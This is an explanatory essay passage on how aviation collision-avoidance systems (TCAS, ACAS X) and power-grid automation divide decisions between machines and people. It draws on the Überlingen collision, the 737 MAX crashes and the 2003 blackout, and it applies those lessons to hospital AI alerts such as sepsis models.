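The copilot had objected when the system first issued a "climb" instruction, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

The FAA says the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed their systems. They would probably also have missed each other if both had followed the controller. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below a cargo jet that stayed level. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed its system.

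German investigators concluded that both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions first. The system maker's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control in one passage, but another passage instructed pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instructions. The cargo airline had based its manual on clearer US guidance.

Aviation authorities had a warning before Überlingen. In January 2001, two Japan Air Lines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. A last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

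### Obeying the machine

ICAO strengthened its rules in March 2003, effective that November. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over the advisory. Pilots who can't comply with an advisory must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to it.

Once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the rules also relieve the controller of responsibility for keeping it apart from the other aircraft in the encounter. When the crew reports "TCAS RA", the controller must reply "Roger" and stop giving those aircraft instructions that would change their paths. The controller resumes responsibility after the crew reports that the conflict is over. One weakness is that the controller may not know about the advisory until a busy pilot reports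 it.

Pilots aren't supposed to decide whether an advisory is necessary. EUROCONTROL says nobody can tell reliably without analysing the data afterwards. In more than two-thirds of European cases, when the advisory appears, the aircraft still have the separation that controllers must maintain. Pilots therefore often obey when they could safely have done nothing, but a needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm.

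In the inequality for when a check is worth its delay, the harm from acting on a wrong output (*H*) is small here, and the harm from each unit of delay (*d*) is very large. Neither is true of giving antibiotics to every patient a sepsis model flags.

Pilots don't always follow a rule, even when it is clear. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of European radar recordings to check how pilots responded to TCAS advisories. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of their study, covers 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds. At eight seconds, pilots had reached the required vertical speed in 38% of cases by one scoring method and 55% by another. The first method counted 34% of responses as in the wrong direction, and the second only 1%.

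That difference probably arises because the second method made more allowance for the several seconds a climbing aircraft needs to stop climbing when told to descend. By either method, nearly half or more of the responses were inadequate. According to FlightGlobal, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%, however long the advisories lasted. The study didn't examine pilots' reasons or measure how much their responses reduced safety.

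One remedy is clearer wording. A version of TCAS published in 2008 uses "level off" instead of "adjust vertical speed, adjust" because some pilots had moved the wrong way after hearing the older instruction. Another is to let the autopilot fly the advisory, which it can do on all Airbus A350s and A380s and on newer models of some other Airbus types. The autopilot then acts autonomously while the pilot watches, which seems reasonable for an instruction the pilot wasn't supposed to question.

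Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software automatically and repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticised the company for not testing how pilots would cope when several other alarms went off at the same time. A hospital that counts on a busy doctor to catch a model's errors makes a similar assumption.

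### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS uses hundreds of hand-written conditions, and changing one can affect the others unexpectedly. TCAS also gave more needless alerts as air traffic increased. The FAA therefore supported the development of a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a large table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance.

For vertical manoeuvres, the table describes a situation by five things: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The designers assigned a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Using a method called dynamic programming, the computer worked backwards from the moment of a possible collision, calculating the average future penalty for each action in each situation. The calculation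 allows for pilots who respond slowly and for unpredictable turns and climbs by the other aircraft.

Suppose a system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 10 to an alert, and chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. If staying silent for another second leaves a 0.05% chance of collision, the expected penalty is 5 points. Advising a climb might reduce the chance to 0.01%, or 1 point, but the alert adds 10, so the system stays silent. A few seconds later, silence leaves a 0.5% chance of collision, or 50 points, while advising a climb leaves a 0.02% chance, or 12 points including the alert, so the system advises a climb.

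In flight, the aircraft's sensors give only an approximate picture. ACAS X therefore considers several possible situations, weights the penalties in the table by how likely each situation is, and picks the action with the lowest average penalty. Sometimes the best action is to wait, because when the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude, another second or two may show whether it will pass above or below.

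To do the calculation, the designers must state how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent a collision. A hospital makes a similar choice when it sets a threshold for sepsis alerts, but it may never write down how it weighs false alarms against missed cases.

### Testing it before and after launch

Engineers used nine months of US radar data to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come near each other, which let them simulate as many encounters as they liked. Near-collisions are so rare that ordinary simulation might need billions of runs to find enough of them, so engineers can simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct for this in the results. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes another method, in which a learning program searches for the most likely ways the system could fail.

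Besides running simulations, the team flew 279 scripted encounters during development and found several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation across the United States then led to further changes in the traffic alerts and in how the system tracked other aircraft. The team spent 15 months tuning the system, alternating between tests and adjustments.

RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. European law has allowed airliners to carry it instead of TCAS since 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. The process was slow, but aircraft from different countries have to coordinate with one another, so regulators can't let each airline install its own version.

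Katz and colleagues report that mid-air collisions involving large jets have fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Onboard collision avoidance systems contributed to the decline, as did better air traffic control, training and procedures. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington at about 300 feet. The collision avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed, but it gives no avoidance instructions (resolution advisories) that close to the ground. Katz and colleagues think the accident shows the need for a helicopter version of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS.

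### Aviation rules for machine learning

ACAS X is easier to check than many medical models because its table is fixed and identical on every aircraft with the same version. Aviation regulators have not yet settled how to approve software that learns its behaviour from data.

The FAA says in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning work, that traditional design-assurance methods are not enough for machine-learning software. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires that AI be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still calls for new standards and certification processes. It also examines run-time assurance, in which simpler software monitors the AI during flight and can take over if the AI behaves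 unsafely.

A joint US and European industry committee has been working since 2019 on how to certify machine learning in aircraft. Slides on its planned standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) finds that the US and European regulators' approaches still differ, so a manufacturer may have to produce separate evidence for each regulator.

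The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed proposals. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that for the first time covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and the draft is not yet a settled rule.

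EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. The hospital examples below are only rough equivalents.

| EASA's level | What the AI does | Rough hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Software that sorts old records for research |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | Sepsis alert |
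| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Closed-loop ventilator |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Fully automatic defibrillator |

EASA says that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether that person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also says that an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its work may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. If people rely on the output without that check, the organisation should have to qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

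EASA's test resembles the fourth criterion in US law on medical software but is stricter, because it depends on whether somebody actually verifies the output rather than on what the maker intends. EASA has not settled who is accountable for highly automated decisions, and lists this among the questions that regulators should ask.

### Relays, automatic controls and operators

In an electricity grid, the speed of a problem largely determines who or what responds.

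| Time available | What responds | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays disconnect a faulty line or machine | Choose the settings in advance |
| Seconds | Generators automatically adjust their output to keep supply and demand in balance | Set limits and watch |
| Minutes | Operators start power stations, reroute power or cut off some customers | Decide, often with software's advice |

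A short circuit can destroy equipment before anyone has read an alarm, so relays act without waiting for human review. One common type of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the result drops sharply. If it falls below a set value, the relay opens a switch to disconnect the line.

Sharma and Pursiainen also accept full automation where people are too slow to act. But they would require a person to approve restoring service or reconfiguring the system, because a mistake there could cause serious harm. In a large crisis, they want people to set the goals and safety limits for any AI. A grid can use all of these arrangements at once.

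### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by a joint task force of the two governments, traces much of the failure to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company.

At 2:14 p.m., the company's alarm software failed without any warning to the operators. Their screens still showed the grid, but no new alarms appeared. Over the next hour and a half, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. People elsewhere phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators largely discounted the reports because their own system had shown no alarms. When servers failed, the company's computer staff restarted them but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

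This is an error of omission, like the missed cancers in the breast screening experiment. People took the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. A hospital could make the same mistake if blood results stopped reaching its sepsis model.

Just before 4:06, another important line disconnected, although it had no short circuit. Other lines had failed, so it was carrying too much current at a low voltage, which its relay wrongly registered as a distant fault. If the voltage drops by 10% and the current rises by 50%, for example, the ratio of voltage to current that the relay calculates falls by 40%. Power then shifted to other lines, whose relays disconnected them too, and the cascade was over within about seven minutes.

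The task force concluded that the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed. They had time to act, but didn't know they needed to. The automatic part of the system acted immediately on a wrong interpretation.

The United States responded by making reliability standards mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces them under federal supervision, now requires grid operators to have a separate monitor that alerts control room staff when the alarm system fails. It also regulates relay settings to keep relays from disconnecting lines merely because they are carrying a heavy load.

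### AI in the control room

AI's most established use in grid operation is forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Some newer tools recommend actions. In the Netherlands, the grid company TenneT has tested GridOptions, software that suggests how to relieve overloaded lines by changing connections at substations. It works on plans for the following day, so engineers have time to compare the options and reject them.

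NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI tools as aids for operators, who still make the decisions. NERC's mandatory standards also hold the grid company responsible for reliability, regardless of which software its staff consulted.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps, valves and power lines. The guidance is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI's risks, consider whether there is a good reason to use it for the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and ensure that systems can fail safely.

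The agencies warn against letting large language models make safety decisions in these settings. They also want operators to keep the skills to run the plant manually, and they want companies to include AI failures in their emergency plans. Hospitals could use much of this advice with few changes, although it mainly addresses deliberate attacks and technical failures rather than disagreements about what good treatment is.

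### What hospitals could copy

Hospitals could begin by deciding, before an emergency, who has the final say. A hospital can decide that a stroke alert always moves a scan to the top of the queue, that a nurse may order a blood test if a doctor hasn't answered within ten minutes, and who decides when the alert and the nurse disagree. It would be foolish to require doctors to always obey a sepsis alert when most alerts are false. The Überlingen collision is a strong argument for giving everyone the same rule, including agency staff and doctors who work at several hospitals.

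#### Investigating accidents

Under international rules, aviation accident investigators aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, a family suing an airline can't use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause as evidence, which makes it easier for people to speak openly. Most hospitals investigate their own accidents, and the FDA does not establish what caused the injuries reported to it. England went further and set up an independent body for health service safety in 2023.

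An independent investigator could compare cases from every hospital that uses a tool and find a fault that would look like bad luck at any one of them. But an investigation helps only if someone acts on it in time. The Japanese recommendations came too late to prevent the Überlingen collision, and the 737 MAX stayed in service after its first crash until a second one more than four months later.

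#### Reporting failures

TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a message whenever they issue a resolution advisory. Researchers and regulators collect these messages to study how the systems and pilots behaved, without waiting for someone to file a report. In North America, after a protective relay disconnects important equipment, the relay's owner must examine whether it acted correctly. Because this review happens afterward, it does not delay the disconnection.

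Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, which gives them some protection from penalties if the mistake was unintentional. A hospital could combine the two methods by automatically saving every alert and response and making it safe for nurses to admit that they dismissed an alert by mistake. Statistics alone would not be enough, since the radar study could show how often pilots disobeyed but not why.

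#### Practising and falling back

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, and NERC requires simulation training for many grid operators. The NTSB recommended simulator training with TCAS in 1993, nine years before the Überlingen collision, but according to the FAA, training still differed between airlines and countries. Doctors and nurses already rehearse cardiac arrests. They could also rehearse a night when the sepsis alerts stop, or a case where an alert conflicts with how the patient looks.

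Aviation limits how long an aircraft can fly without a working collision avoidance system. The usual European limit is ten days, and Germany allows only three, but the radar study found 14 aircraft that flew without the system for two weeks. Controllers still keep aircraft apart while the system is out. A hospital could set a similar limit for a broken alert and specify what replaces it, such as a nurse screening patients every few hours.

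#### Answering for automatic actions

Aviation defines the duties of pilots and controllers more clearly than it assigns legal blame. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company and gave three of them suspended prison sentences. For international flights, the Montreal Convention, a treaty, makes the airline pay proven damages for a passenger's death up to roughly $200,000, regardless of fault. Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by showing that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

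A similar rule for hospitals would let patients receive some compensation without proving fault, but aviation accidents are easier to identify. When a patient with sepsis dies, it may be unclear whether the software, the treatment or the illness caused the death, so somebody would still have to decide which deaths qualify.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating oversight into layers. In its example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist corrects individual results, while other people watch for patterns across many patients and enforce the rules. Pilots, relay engineers and regulators already divide the work roughly this way.

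### What does not carry over

Patients vary much more than aircraft. ACAS X can choose a vertical manoeuvre from five facts about two aircraft, and engineers know roughly how fast each can climb. No similarly short list describes a patient with an infection, kidney disease and a dozen medicines. Engineers can simulate billions of encounters between aircraft because physics limits what can happen next, but nobody can yet simulate patients nearly as well.

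The right answer is also less clear in medicine. After a flight, investigators can measure how close two aircraft came and calculate what would have happened if a pilot had turned the other way. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient had sepsis even after reading the whole record, or about whether treatment was right for someone dying of cancer who wanted to go home. While all passengers on an aircraft want to avoid a collision, two patients with the same test results may reasonably want different care.

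Finally, every TCAS or ACAS X unit follows a published international standard, so the systems on two aircraft use compatible rules and can coordinate. Hospitals use different sepsis models, adjust them to their own patients and choose their own thresholds. For a doctor who changes hospitals, the same score may mean something different. National rules could standardise how a tool reports missing data, records its version and hands over to a person. But a single national threshold for sepsis alerts would work badly, because even the same model needs different thresholds at different hospitals.
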